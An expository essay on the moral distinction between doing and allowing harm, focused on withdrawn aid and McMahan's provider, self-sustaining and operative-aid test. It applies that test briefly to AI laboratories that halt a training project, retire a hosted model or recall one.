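# Withdrawing aid already under way, and what it implies for halting AI projects

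## Doing harm, allowing harm and taking help away

Moral philosophers distinguish between doing harm and allowing it. A person does harm by being its source, as a poisoner is, and allows harm by failing to prevent it, or by no longer preventing it, when its source lies elsewhere. Many people think that doing harm needs the stronger justification, a view called the doctrine of doing and allowing. The doctrine is fairly easy to apply to a shooting, or to a bystander who throws no rope to a drowning man, but much harder to apply to help that someone begins to give and then takes away. A doctor who switches off a ventilator has certainly done something, but the patient dies of a disease that the doctor did not cause. The same difficulty arises when a company abandons an AI project that would have helped people, or shuts down a system that they already use.

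*The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a survey of the literature, illustrates the distinction between doing and allowing harm with two cases in which no help is withdrawn. In the first, a mountain rescue worker is driving two badly injured men, Alistair and Bryan, to hospital when he sees a third man, Charlie, stuck in the path of a rolling boulder. If he stopped to free Charlie, Alistair and Bryan would die, so he drives past, and the boulder crushes Charlie. In the second, the boulder is blocking the road, and the worker can get through in time only by pushing it down on Charlie, whom other rescuers would have reached eventually. He pushes it. One man dies and two live in both cases, yet driving past seems permissible and pushing the boulder does not. The survey explains this difference by the doctrine of doing and allowing, which holds that saving two lives may justify allowing a death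 without justifying inflicting one.

The companion article *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* argues that if the difference between doing and allowing harm has no moral weight, then either people may kill to protect their own projects or they must sacrifice far more than they now do to save strangers.

The doctrine concerns what it takes to justify a harm. It does not imply that every case of allowing harm is less bad than every case of doing it. In 1975 the American philosopher James Rachels compared two men. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. Jones goes in to drown his own cousin for the same reason, finds the boy already face down in the water, and watches him drown. Rachels thought the two men equally bad and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that this does not follow, using an analogy given in the Stanford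 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Police can justify entering a house without permission more easily than ordinary citizens can, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse than a citizen's. Similarly, allowing a death may be easier to justify than killing, but allowing one without justification is still as bad as murder. Someone who stops helping therefore still has to give a reason for stopping.

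Philippa Foot, the British philosopher whose work began the modern debate, used rights to explain why it matters how a death comes about. In *Killing and Letting Die*, she says that people have rights against interference and sometimes also rights to goods or services, for example because of a promise. Interference typically takes more to justify than withholding goods or services. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing II* tries to explain this difference through ownership. It argues that a person's body and belongings are his only if others must not damage them and he may refuse to let others use them. If that is right, the permission to allow harm is largely a permission to withhold what is one's own, so it matters a good deal whose body or belongings provided the help.

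### Foot's four relations to a harm

Foot draws the line by treating a particular harm as the result of a particular sequence of events, such as a fall or the course of a disease, and asking how a person is related to that sequence. In her developed view there are four possible relations. Three of the examples below come from *Morality and Consequences* (1980), a set of lectures in which Jonathan Bennett imagined a vehicle on a slope above a cliff. The example of sustaining adapts one from Woollard's *Doing and Allowing, Threats and Sequences* (2008).

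- Starting the sequence: John pushes a parked car, which rolls over the cliff.
- Sustaining it: the car is about to roll to a stop short of the edge, and John gives it another shove.
- Removing an obstacle to it: the car is rolling towards a rock that would stop it, and John kicks the rock away.
- Not stepping in: the car is rolling, and John could put a rock in its path but leaves the rock where it is.

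Foot counts starting or sustaining a harmful sequence as doing harm, and removing an obstacle to it or not stepping in as allowing harm. The two kinds of allowing go back to *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (Foot 1967), which illustrates not stepping in with a man who lets a tap go on leaking, and removing an obstacle with a man who pulls out a plug and lets the water run. Foot later added sustaining, in a footnote, to cover people who do harm by pushing along a sequence they did not begin. Removing an obstacle is now called enabling harm.

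Bennett draws the line elsewhere. He groups the man who kicks the rock away with the man who pushes the car, since in both stories the car goes over the cliff because of something John did. Only in the last story is the car lost because of something he did not do. Foot and Bennett thus agree about three of the four relations but disagree about removing an obstacle, the one that matters for withdrawn help.

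Foot's account also does not fully explain when a harm is merely allowed. Her early wording suggests that a harmful sequence must already be under way before anyone can merely allow it, but Quinn found a case that does not fit. A man regularly refuels his aged neighbour's furnace before it runs out. One day he rushes off to save some friends, the furnace goes cold, and the neighbour dies. The man has allowed the death, yet it seems odd to say that the neighbour was already in danger in a warm house with a reliable friend. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* concludes that the order of events does not matter, and that the harmful sequence must instead be suitably independent of the agent. But the neighbour would have lived had the man behaved differently, so the death is not independent of the man in the ordinary causal sense, and Foot does not say in what other sense it is. Woollard adds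 that Foot gives no rule for distinguishing someone who sustains a sequence from someone who removes an obstacle to it, since both make a harm happen that would otherwise not have happened.

### Distinctions that are easy to confuse with it

Whether someone does harm or merely allows it does not depend on whether they move. Foot's example is an actor who spoils a play by failing to turn up. He may have spent the evening in an armchair, but nobody would say that he merely allowed the play to be spoiled. Conversely, a donor might ring her attorney to cancel a direct debit that would have fed a starving child. She has acted, yet what she has done seems no different in kind from never having set up the payment.

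The *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* traces the donor example to Bennett's lectures, which give a version with different details and a different conclusion. In Bennett's version, the speaker learns that his accountant, through a misunderstanding, is about to sign away a tenth of his income to pay for a village well, and he telephones to stop it. Bennett finds no moral difference between this and simply not sending the money, and takes this as evidence that the contrast between "because he did" and "because he didn't" never has moral weight. He anticipated the reply that the telephone call may only be a way of not giving, in which case the example doesn't count against the doctrine but shows that an act can count as allowing harm. Most later discussion has used the example to show this, although philosophers still dispute both the donor and the actor examples.

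The distinction between doing and allowing harm is also separate from intention. Foot compares merchants who sold cooking oil they knew to be poisonous with unemployed gravediggers who passed on the same oil to create business for themselves. The gravediggers intended the deaths and the merchants did not, but both did harm. Someone can also allow harm intentionally, as when a man lets a child drown in order to inherit the child's money. The distinction doesn't track blame either. People who kill in self-defence do harm and may be blameless, while parents who let their children starve allow harm and are to blame. Defining "doing harm" as "harming in a blameworthy way" would also make the claim that doing harm is harder to justify true by definition, and so uninformative.

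Asking whether the victim would have been better off had the agent never existed is an unreliable way to tell doing harm from allowing it, and it gives wrong answers in both directions. By this test, the agent did harm if the victim would have been better off, and otherwise only allowed it. The test can appeal to a provider who has withdrawn help, since without the provider there would often have been no help at all. Shelly Kagan imagined a king who refuses food to his younger brother, who has squandered his inheritance and starves. Had the king never existed, the brother would have had the throne and plenty to eat, so by this test the king killed him, though he plainly only let him die. Frances Howard-Snyder imagined a Gestapo torturer, Franz, whose colleague Hans would have tortured the same victim to death in the same way had Franz stayed at home. By this test Franz only allowed the death,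 though he plainly killed the victim. That people would have had nothing without the provider, or that someone else would have done the same thing anyway, may bear on how bad a decision was, but neither shows that it was a case of allowing harm.

### Why withdrawn help is the hard case

In this debate, a barrier is anything that holds back a harm, such as a net, a machine, a medicine or a regular payment. Someone who removes a barrier resembles the man who pushes the boulder, because he acts and someone dies as a result, but he also resembles the man who drives past, because something else causes the fall or the disease. Foot classifies the removal by the source of the harm, so she counts it as allowing harm. Quinn asks whether the agent's most direct contribution to the harm was an action or an inaction. This seems to make every active removal a case of doing harm, though he thought some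 exceptions might be needed and never spelled them out.

Treating every removal as allowing harm has uncomfortable results, and so does treating every removal as doing harm. On the first view, an enemy who pulls away the safety net from under a falling man merely allows him to die. Even a shooting could count as allowing harm, because, as Jonathan Schaffer pointed out, the trigger in many guns fires the bullet by removing a barrier. On the second view, a donor who cancels her own direct debit harms the child much as a thief who stole its food would. The verdict on a doctor who ends treatment would also depend on the equipment. Switching off an ordinary respirator would count as doing harm, but if the respirator had to be turned on each morning, the doctor could end treatment by leaving it off, which would count as allowing harm. Yet Foot remarks that the two machines would raise the same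 moral problems.

Bennett suspected that nothing real lies behind talk of "letting" a patient die by turning off life support. He thought people speak this way because they picture death as straining to happen and the machine as standing in its way, and he could see nothing in the world that matched this picture. He left open that someone might yet find what lay behind it. Jeff McMahan made the most influential attempt in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993). Under his rule, removing a barrier to harm counts as allowing the harm only if the remover provided the barrier and it either still depends on him or has not yet begun to work. In the abstract, he suggests that once the distinction is clear, the intuitions behind it may look less well grounded than one could wish.

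### What hangs on it for an AI laboratory

Suppose a laboratory is training a model to detect tuberculosis in chest scans and stops halfway because it has begun to doubt that the model is safe. Some patients then die whom an early diagnosis would have saved. Tuberculosis killed them, and the laboratory ended a project that might have prevented their deaths. If the decision is a case of allowing harm, a serious worry about other people's safety may well justify it. If it is a case of doing harm, the laboratory is in roughly the same position toward those patients as the rescue worker with the boulder is toward Charlie, and the good of others will not ordinarily justify the decision.

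The classification matters even more when going on would itself hurt people. Foot contrasts two officials. The driver of a runaway tram must steer into five men or into one, and since he will injure someone whatever he does, he should injure the fewest. A judge can save five hostages from a mob only by having an innocent man executed, and he may not do it, because his duty not to injure outweighs his duty to bring aid. Suppose that continuing a project would do harm while a halt would only allow it. The laboratory is then in the judge's position and may not press on, even if the people it would help outnumber those it would injure. If the halt does harm too, the laboratory is in the driver's position and has to compare the injuries on each side. (Whether the harm from a dangerous model would be the laboratory's own doing, when other people misuse it, is a further question.)

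Halts also differ from one another. Cancelling a release withholds something that nobody yet has. Retiring a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's computers and that people use over a network, ends a service that a clinic may be relying on that night. A recall goes further, since it takes back or disables a model that users already hold. One verdict is unlikely to fit all of these cases. Little of the literature addresses them directly, and the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* reports Woollard's 2023 view that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms and conventions that do not yet exist.

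Someone judging a withdrawal can take the questions below in order. An early answer sometimes makes a later question unnecessary. Under McMahan's rule, for example, a stranger who takes away another person's net has done harm whether or not the net needed tending.

1. Who provided the aid, and whose resources does it use?
2. Would it go on working without anything more from its provider, and was it already holding back the harm?
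3. Did the recipients give up other protection, or become more vulnerable, because they had it?
4. Does the verdict survive comparison with rival accounts of withdrawn aid, and with what surveys show about ordinary judgement?
5. What follows for an AI project that stops midway, or for a release that its developer cancels?
6. What follows for a service that closes, or for a model that its developer takes back from users?
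7. How does the harm from withdrawing compare with the danger of carrying on?

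## McMahan's test for withdrawn aid

In *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, McMahan looked for the empirical criteria by which people sort deaths into killings and lettings die. He considered only cases in which someone removes life-supporting aid or protection. Killing is one way of doing harm and letting die is one way of allowing it, so his answer can serve as a test for withdrawn aid in general.

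McMahan identified three facts about a removal of aid that affect how it should count: whether the remover provided the aid, whether the aid is self-sustaining, and whether it is operative yet. Self-sustaining aid would keep working without further effort or resources from the provider. Operative aid is already holding back the harm. Someone judging a case can ask about these facts in this order.

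1. Did the remover provide the barrier, or does he act for whoever did? If neither, he does harm, and the other two questions do not arise.
2. Does the barrier need more from its provider to go on working? If so, removing it allows harm.
3. If it needs nothing more, is it already holding the harm back? If so, removing it does harm. If not, removing it allows harm.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy turns these answers into a rule: a removal that meets the conditions merely allows harm, and any other removal does harm. McMahan's 1993 paper makes a more cautious claim, which Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2005) quote in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*. He gives conditions under which a remover lets someone die, but does not say that these are the only such conditions. He also requires that the remover did not cause the victim's need for aid.

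The idea behind the questions is that an agent who ends a person's safety takes something away if the person was safe without further help, but only stops helping if the person still depended on him. Lange, in *On Fetal Rights*, an essay on abortion that works through McMahan's cases, quotes McMahan's general principle that if the victim will live without any further intervention by the agent and nevertheless dies, the agent has killed him. Lange points out that the principle must also require that the victim die because of something the agent did. Otherwise, anyone who had ever intervened in the life of a person now dead would have killed that person.

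### Is the remover the provider?

In the first Burning Building case, a person jumps from the top of a burning building. A firefighter quickly puts a self-standing net underneath and runs off to help elsewhere. The jumper's enemy then pulls the net away, and the jumper hits the ground. The enemy provided none of the aid, so he did harm. The same goes for an enemy who sneaks into a hospital and turns off the respirator that is keeping a patient alive. The respirator needs electricity and nursing, but he provides neither, so the second question doesn't apply.

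McMahan compares this enemy with a doctor who switches off the same machine with official sanction, and he counts the doctor as allowing the death. The doctor probably neither bought the respirator nor pays to run it, so he provides it only in an extended sense. McMahan allows for this by accepting that one person can act on another's behalf, or that several people can act as a team. Persson and Savulescu give the example of a doctor who disconnects a dependent patient from a living provider's body at the provider's request. On McMahan's view, this doctor lets the patient die, just as the provider would have by disconnecting himself. For the same reason, it does not matter whether a firefighter moves the net he set up or a colleague moves it for him.

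What matters here is whether the person acts with the authority to withdraw the aid, not who employs them or how they feel about the patient. A nurse who hates a patient and switches off the respirator on her own initiative is in the enemy's position, even though she works for the hospital that provides it. A doctor who also hates the patient, but switches it off because the hospital has properly decided to end treatment, is in the hospital's position.

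Persson and Savulescu object that the remover does the same thing whoever sent him. They would consider authorisation only when judging whether the act was permissible, not when classifying it. Similarly, they argue, a woman who does not feed a baby makes the same omission whether or not she is the mother, but she does wrong only if she has a duty to feed the baby. McMahan could grant that the movements are the same and still insist that the cases differ in whose help has ended. If a colleague moves the net, the fire brigade has stopped helping the jumper, whereas if the enemy moves it, the brigade has not stopped helping but someone else has cut the jumper off from its help. But whether a person has authority to act for a provider is partly a legal or moral matter, so this answer makes classification less purely empirical than McMahan's stated aim suggests.

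A person can provide aid without meaning to. In *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994), McMahan applies his account to someone who ducks to avoid a threat, which then hits the person behind him. Had he not ducked, he would have saved the other person by shielding him, perhaps without knowing it. Ducking therefore counts as an active refusal to save, not as an act of harming.

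*On Harming and Killing* (2005), McMahan's reply to his critics, applies the same idea to a harm other than death. A poor man tries to take a wallet containing a million dollars, and its owner holds on to it. The owner lets the man be poor, because the aid he withholds is his own. Someone who prevents the man from earning money from a third person makes him poor, and so, it seems, does someone who prevents him from stealing a third person's wallet. McMahan offers this last verdict as evidence that his test does not simply count permissible acts as allowing harm, since stopping the theft is permissible but the test still counts it as making the man poor.

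### Does the barrier need more from its provider?

In Aborted Rescue, a swimmer reaches a drowning man, who panics and threatens to drown the swimmer too. The swimmer pushes him off, and the man drowns. The rescue was still in progress and needed more from the swimmer, so by McMahan's test he allowed the death. McMahan thought it absurd that the swimmer's first efforts to help could make him a killer. Persson and Savulescu do not find it absurd, since they think killing is sometimes as permissible as letting die. If the swimmer had known what would happen, he could permissibly have stayed out of the water, and they see no reason why pushing the man off should be any worse. They and McMahan agree that the swimmer was entitled to push the man off, but disagree about how to describe the act.

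Dutch Boy has the same structure but a much less sympathetic agent. As Lange retells it, a boy notices a crack in a dike and plugs it with his finger to stop the sea from flooding his town. He tries to alert others and fails. After several hours he is bored and hungry, so he takes his finger out, and the flood kills several people. The dike held only while he kept the crack plugged, so he allowed the deaths. That doesn't excuse him, since boredom and hunger are poor reasons for letting people drown.

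By contrast, McMahan counts Pipe Sealer as a case of killing. A man notices a crack in a pipe that threatens to spill poison into another person's water supply, and repairs it. Later he removes the repair, and the other person dies of poisoning. He provided the barrier, as the boy did, but the repair was complete and needed nothing more from him. If he had noticed the crack and done nothing, he would only have allowed the death. Once he has repaired it, on McMahan's view, he kills by removing the repair, even though this returns the pipe to the state in which he found it. The verdict is the same however long the repair was in place, provided it was finished and working.

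The authorised doctor is less straightforward, because a respirator can run all night without anyone touching it. If "more from its provider" meant only further action, the machine might count as self-sustaining, and switching it off would be doing harm. McMahan says that a running machine draws continuously on its provider's resources and has opportunity costs, since the provider could use those resources for something else. Resources therefore count as well as effort. On this reading the test also gives the expected verdict in a case of Samuel Rickless's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, in which a doctor unplugs one patient from a respirator in order to save five others. (Devices that doctors implant in a patient's body are harder to place.)

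Counting resources also has an odd consequence, which McMahan acknowledges. Someone who breeds fish, keeps them in his own aquarium and then takes them out would be letting them die, because he provided the water that kept them alive, whereas someone who takes fish out of the sea kills them. Persson and Savulescu add that if one fish from the sea had slipped into the aquarium, the owner who emptied it would let all the fish die except that one, which he would kill. McMahan could answer that the aquarium was by then keeping the stray alive too. That would remove the exception, but the owner would still merely be letting his fish die when he lifts them out of the water.

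### Is it operative yet?

Some aid needs nothing more from its provider but has not yet arrived. McMahan takes two examples from Kagan. In one, a donor posts a cheque that will save someone's life, then intercepts it and tears it up. In the other, he gives the cheque to a friend to post, then tells the friend not to. The recipient would have lived if the donor had done nothing further, so it is hard to say that the aid needed more from him. Yet both seem to be cases of letting die. McMahan's third question deals with these cases by treating a provider who calls back aid before it has taken effect as allowing the harm.

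Impoverished Village is McMahan's version of Bennett's story about the accountant, with people's lives at stake instead of a well. The accountant acts for his client, so the client is the one providing the aid. The money has not yet reached anyone when the client telephones to stop the payment, so the client allows the deaths.

The third question also has to settle the second Burning Building case, in which the firefighter who set up the net moves it to another building, where it will break the fall of two other people, and the first jumper dies. McMahan counts this as allowing the death. The net stands by itself, so if self-sustaining means needing no further attention, the second question does not support this verdict. But the net has not yet caught anyone, and in that sense it is not operative. Suppose instead that a net is already holding a climber above a gorge, and the man who hung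 it takes it down to save two other people. If the net needed nothing more from him, he does harm under the rule, although his reasons are the same as the firefighter's.

It is not obvious why so much should depend on whether the person has landed. The test in McMahan's general principle is whether the victim would live without further intervention by the agent, and the jumper would have lived if the firefighter had done nothing more. To get the verdict he wants, McMahan has to treat aid on its way as something the provider is still giving. Lange accepts this for the cheques, on the ground that the donor's help is still required. This is somewhat harder to accept for a net that the firefighter has already put in place and left.

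The table gives the answers and the verdict for each case. "Not asked" means that an earlier answer had already settled it.

| Case | Is the remover the provider? | Does the barrier need more from its provider? | Is it operative yet? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning Building: the enemy takes the net | No | Not asked | Not asked | Doing harm |
| Burning Building: the firefighter moves the net to save others | Yes | No | No | Allowing harm |
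| Respirator: the enemy switches it off | No | Not asked | Not asked | Doing harm |
| Respirator: the authorised doctor switches it off | Yes, on the hospital's behalf | Yes | Not asked | Allowing harm |
| Impoverished Village | Yes | No | No | Allowing harm |
| Aborted Rescue | Yes | Yes | Not asked | Allowing harm |
| Dutch Boy | Yes | Yes | Not asked | Allowing harm |
| Pipe Sealer | Yes | No | Yes | Doing harm |

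### When the remover also caused the need

The swimmer did not push the drowning man into the water, and the boy did not crack the dike. If they had, the proviso in McMahan's 1993 sentence would apply, and the sentence would no longer show that they merely let people die. McMahan does not think that someone who pushes a non-swimmer into deep water and then refuses to pull her out has only let her drown, because the push killed her.

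In *The Ethics of Killing* (2002), McMahan judges each act in such cases separately. Suppose a man infects someone with a deadly disease, keeps the victim alive for a while by connecting him to his own body, and then disconnects himself. According to Persson and Savulescu, McMahan holds that the disconnection in itself is letting die. The man has still killed the victim, but by infecting him. By disconnecting himself, he lets his earlier act become a killing.

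This leaves open how much it takes to justify the disconnection. Some recent work on people who let their own past acts do harm suggests that it takes more than in an ordinary case of allowing harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hanna's discussion of a woman who has poisoned a teapot and can still warn the one person who will drink from it. If she can either give the warning or save five strangers from drowning, it seems that she must give the warning, though she should save the five if she were not the poisoner. But if she could give the warning only by driving over an unconscious person, it seems that she may not do so, even if five people were about to drink the tea. If letting them drink were equivalent to poisoning them now, she would be choosing between harming one person and harming five, and she should harm the one. Letting one's own past act do harm thus seems to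 fall between doing harm and merely allowing it. Hanna's cases concern warnings, not withdrawn aid, but it would be surprising if someone who had caused the need for aid were as free to withdraw it as a passing benefactor.

Persson and Savulescu raise a different problem with the case of a man who infects the victim and later switches off a machine that someone else has provided. By McMahan's test he kills the victim twice, first by infecting him and then by switching off the machine, which they consider one killing too many. They would say that he kills only by infecting him, and that by switching off the machine he causes the disease to kill. The objection is much weaker if we ask which acts do harm instead of counting killings. Someone who poisons a man and then smashes the antidote that a neighbour has brought has contributed twice to the same death, and it isn't strange to require the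 stronger justification for both acts.

### What changed in 2002

*The Ethics of Killing* calls the parties the Provider and the Remover, and states the main claim more simply. A Remover who is also the Provider merely lets a person die when he withdraws the source of that person's life support. McMahan still distinguishes self-sustaining aid from aid in progress. Without that distinction, the claim would count the man who unseals the pipe as letting his victim die. McMahan also still holds that others can act on the Provider's behalf.

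Besides treating people who caused the need differently, the later book changes the emphasis of the second question. In 1993 McMahan explained the respirator verdict by the continuous drain on the provider and the opportunities the provider loses. In 2002 he says that aid may fail to be self-sustaining even when it needs no further action, if it uses resources that properly belong to the provider. The two explanations usually lead to the same verdict, but they could lead to different ones for a machine that is no burden to its owner and that nobody else needs. If the burden is what matters, the machine is arguably self-sustaining, and an owner who switches it off does harm. If ownership is enough, he allows harm.

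The 2002 wording makes the test easier to apply to machines, but it is open to a counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an innocent man standing on a gallows with a noose round his neck. Someone pulls the lever and opens the trap door. If the person who pulls the lever owns the trap door, his property has been holding the man up, so the barrier may not count as self-sustaining, in which case the hanging counts as merely allowing harm. Persson and Savulescu also object that "properly belong" makes the test depend on moral judgement. McMahan replies that owning something does not always make it permissible to take it back.

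### Do motives explain the verdicts?

The enemy in McMahan's first pair wants the jumper dead, and the firefighter wants to save lives. People may be responding to that difference and not to who provided the net. They may be appalled by the enemy and so say that he killed the jumper, when he allowed a death without justification. Or they may admire the firefighter and so say that he merely allowed a death, when he did harm and was justified in doing it.

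Rickless takes the first view. He holds that removing a safety net always counts as allowing harm, and that malice distorts people's judgement of the enemy. To show this, he replaces the enemy with a passer-by who moves the net from under one person to save five. He judges that the passer-by, like the firefighter, merely allows the death. McMahan's test gives a different answer, because the passer-by did not provide the net and does not act for the fire brigade. If Rickless's judgement is right, his case is a counterexample to the first question.

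Motives affect how people describe these cases. In *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, Woollard imagines someone who takes his own net away only because he doesn't want the fire to damage its expensive frame. She expects that many people would call this murder, but not say the same of someone who refused to bring his net in the first place. Kai Draper calls the agent in a very similar case a murderer. Woollard's explanation is that removing the net is an action, and people are tempted to treat any harm that comes about through an action as harm the agent has done. She thinks we still need a separate distinction between doing and allowing harm, because otherwise cancelling a donation or ducking a missile would count as doing harm.

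To test whether motive accounts for the whole difference, Woollard compares two cases with the same motive. A man's wife, Violet, is trapped at the top of a burning building, and he needs a net to save her. The only net available is already in place under someone falling from a nearby building. Everyone involved is a private citizen, so official duties play no part. In the first case, the husband owns the net and takes it back. In the second, the falling person owns it, and the husband takes it anyway. Woollard judges that the husband merely allows the death in the first case, which is permissible, but does harm in the second, which is not. Most readers will probably agree that the cases are very different, and the husband's motive can't explain the difference because it is the same in both.

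Woollard's pair of cases is less decisive against Rickless. His passer-by takes a net that belongs neither to him nor to the victim, and uses it to save five people instead of one. Someone who agreed with Rickless could also say that the second husband looks worse because of the theft. The pair also does not bear directly on McMahan's first question, which is about who provided the net, because Woollard varies who owns it. In most of McMahan's cases the owner and the provider are the same person or body, so those cases cannot show which of the two matters.

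## Deciding whose resources supply the aid

People sometimes help with things that belong to somebody else. Suppose a garden wall is about to fall on a child whose foot is stuck under it, and a passer-by props the wall up with a neighbour's ladder. If the neighbour takes the ladder back, it is hard to say whether he has withdrawn his own aid, because he owns the ladder, or interfered with the passer-by's, because the passer-by put it there.

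McMahan would probably say that the neighbour was helping too, although he had done nothing. In *The Ethics of Killing* he holds that when one person draws on another's resources, that alone can count as aid, whether or not the owner knows about it. For example, the prow of a boat might push an unconscious swimmer towards the shore without the skipper noticing. If the skipper does notice, and drops anchor to fish, he lets the swimmer die.

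Ownership matters because some aid takes no effort. The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a woman who wakes to find that other people have connected her to an unconscious violinist. He has a kidney ailment and will die unless he can use her body until he recovers. She need only stay where she is. If aid counted as ongoing only while its provider made an effort, hers would be self-sustaining, and unplugging herself would count as killing the violinist. McMahan thinks most people would say that she lets him die. His explanation is that the violinist survives on resources that properly belong to her, so she is still saving him when she stops.

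McMahan uses "resources" broadly, to include actions, possessions, money and political power as well as bodies. He claims only that it "can be appropriate" to see the owner of these resources as keeping the other person alive, and he admits that this leaves large grey areas. A body is the easiest case because hardly anyone disputes whose it is. Ladders and machines are harder because people disagree about what owners may do with them when someone's life depends on them.

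### Woollard's account and Drive-Away

McMahan uses ownership to decide whether aid is still continuing, while Woollard uses it to decide whether the loss of a barrier is part of what harmed the victim. She develops this account, which has four steps, in the book that Blair (2015) reviews in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*.

1. Find the fact about the agent's behaviour on which the harm depends, and the facts that connect it to the harm.
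2. Positive facts, about what is the case, can be part of the harmful sequence. Negative facts, about what is not the case, are normally just conditions for it. The exception is a negative fact that goes against what people normally take for granted, such as an actor's absence from his own performance.
3. The absence of a barrier is a negative fact, so it normally stays outside the sequence. It becomes part of the sequence if the barrier belonged to the victim, or to a third party who had legitimately authorised its use to protect the victim. The same is true if the victim had some other claim to the barrier that did not rest on need.
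4. If an unbroken chain of facts that count runs from the agent's behaviour to the harm, the agent does harm. Otherwise he allows it.

Woollard (2019), in *Barry and Øverland on doing, allowing, and enabling harm*, applies the account to a case she calls Drive-Away. A boulder is rolling towards Victor, who cannot get off the slope below. His car is in the boulder's path and would stop it, but Bob drives the car away and the boulder crushes Victor. Bob's action leads to the death only through the car's absence, a negative fact that would normally break the sequence from action to harm. But because the car is Victor's, its absence is part of the sequence, and Bob does harm.

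Now suppose that the car is Bob's own but everything else, including his movements, is the same. The car's absence is now only a negative fact about Bob's property, so the chain breaks and Bob allows the death. Woollard tests the difference with a case in which a snake has bitten Bob and he will die unless he drives to hospital at once. She thinks he may take his own car, even though Victor will die, but may not take Victor's.

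She treats the two cars differently because, by default, other people leave alone the property that we are using. She thinks Bob needs a stronger reason to take Victor's car because taking it would be harming Victor. She also thinks that allowing harm by acting is worse than allowing it by not acting, so she does not treat Bob's driving off in his own car as morally the same as never having parked there.

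Woollard's account differs from McMahan's over barriers that nobody owns. If a stranger kicks away a loose rock that would have stopped a runaway car, Woollard counts him as allowing the crash, because the rock did not belong to the victim. McMahan counts him as a killer, because the rock was there independently of him. Many people will side with McMahan, and it seems a weakness in Woollard's account that so much should depend on whether someone owned the rock. She can reply that the stranger's act is still harder to justify than standing by would have been.

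Blair objects to the second step. A woman who is fed up with car thieves removes the brake cable from her own car, and a thief steals the car, crashes and dies. She seems to have done harm, although the cable was hers. Woollard can explain this, because people take it for granted that cars have brakes. Blair then imagines a neighbourhood where owners remove their brake cables so often that thieves expect it. On Woollard's account, the woman would merely allow the death there. Someone who sets off a bomb that uses up the oxygen in the air would also merely allow people to suffocate, provided that the war had gone on long enough for such bombs to be common, and that can't be right. Woollard could say that "normally" refers to what people are entitled to count on, not to what usually happens. This would deal with the bomb but add a second moral notion to the account, alongside ownership.

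Blair's other cases are less serious objections. In one, a man pushes a car down a slope, and the car starts a landslide that sweeps away a rock which would have stopped the car. The rock's absence seems to break the sequence from the push to the death, yet the man clearly kills the driver. Woollard replies that the death would have depended on the push even if someone else had moved the rock. Blair answers that a stabbing also kills through an absence, because blood stops reaching the victim's brain. The ownership step may help with the stabbing, since the blood was the victim's own and its absence should therefore count as part of the sequence.

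### Kamm on what the victim loses

Frances Kamm, another American philosopher, holds that letting die has two essential features, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The victim loses only life that he would have had with the agent's help at that time, and helping him would interfere with the agent. These features make letting die easier to justify, because the victim has a stronger claim, relative to the agent, to whatever he has independently of the agent's current efforts.

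The violinist loses only what he would have had through the woman's continued help, which would require her to stay attached to him. But the people below McMahan's sealed pipe were already safe without further effort from the man who sealed it, because the repair was finished. When he removes the seal, he takes away safety that no longer depended on his help.

Read literally, "efforts" would leave out Bob's parked car, which protects Victor while Bob does nothing. Kamm's account matches Woollard's verdict on Drive-Away only if help from a person's property counts as help from that person. So, like the other two accounts, it seems to need a view about who owns what.

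Kamm also allows that a killing may share these features, and she regards such a killing as morally equivalent to letting die. In an example from *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, a machine supplies a dying patient with a drug, and his body adapts to it so thoroughly that he dies of shock, rather than his disease, when doctors stop the machine. Stopping it is a killing because it produces a new cause of death. But he loses only life that the machine would have given him, and Persson and Savulescu note that Kamm concedes this killing has practically the same moral weight as ending the aid and letting him die. So for Kamm, the source of what the victim loses can matter more than whether the act counts as a killing.

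A 1998 passage on the debate site ProCon makes a similar argument about machines. On this view, someone who stops his own life-saving machine lets the patient die, even if he had left it running and came back to stop it. So does someone who stops another person's machine on behalf of its owner or the patient, which means the patient's permission can have the same effect as the owner's.

### The circularity charge

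McMahan wanted his criteria to be empirical, but Persson and Savulescu argue in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid* that the ownership clause is not empirical. In their view, resources "properly belong" to someone when he may rightfully use them, and he acts within his rights when he takes them back. They suspect that McMahan unknowingly classifies some withdrawals as letting die because they are permissible.

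If so, it would be circular to say that a doctor may switch off a respirator because doing so is only letting die. Persson and Savulescu avoid this circularity by leaving ownership out of their analysis. On their account, a person lets something happen only if things turn out as they would have if he had made no decision about it. Anyone who removes working aid changes what happens, so he causes the death, whoever owns the aid.

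Thomson, at the other extreme, openly accepts a moral element. Persson and Savulescu report that she thinks an agent lets a patient die only if he is at liberty to do what results in the death. A mother who starves her baby has no such liberty, so on this view she does not let it die. McMahan, Persson and Savulescu all reject this conclusion.

In *On Harming and Killing*, McMahan argues that taking back your own resources can be wrong even when it merely allows harm, and may be permissible even when it kills. Suppose a rich woman lets a poor man live in her mansion, wear fine clothes and drive her limousine. If she turns him out, she does not make him poor but merely stops protecting him from his poverty. McMahan says this holds even if she acts wrongly, for example because she promised the man's mother to support him for another six months. Now suppose a thief has a man's kidney removed,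 receives it as a transplant and lives with it for a considerable time. McMahan thinks most people would allow the victim to take his kidney back, but says the victim would kill the thief by doing so.

These examples are a good answer to the suspicion that McMahan simply derives his classifications from his moral verdicts. They do not make the clause empirical, since applying it still requires knowing whose mansion it is. The kidney case also raises a problem. The kidney still belongs by right to the man who lost it, so on the 2002 wording, if he took it back, he would seem to be withdrawing his own resources and letting the thief die. McMahan says he would have accepted this conclusion before he read Persson and Savulescu. He now thinks what matters is whether the thief possesses the kidney stably, whoever has the right to it.

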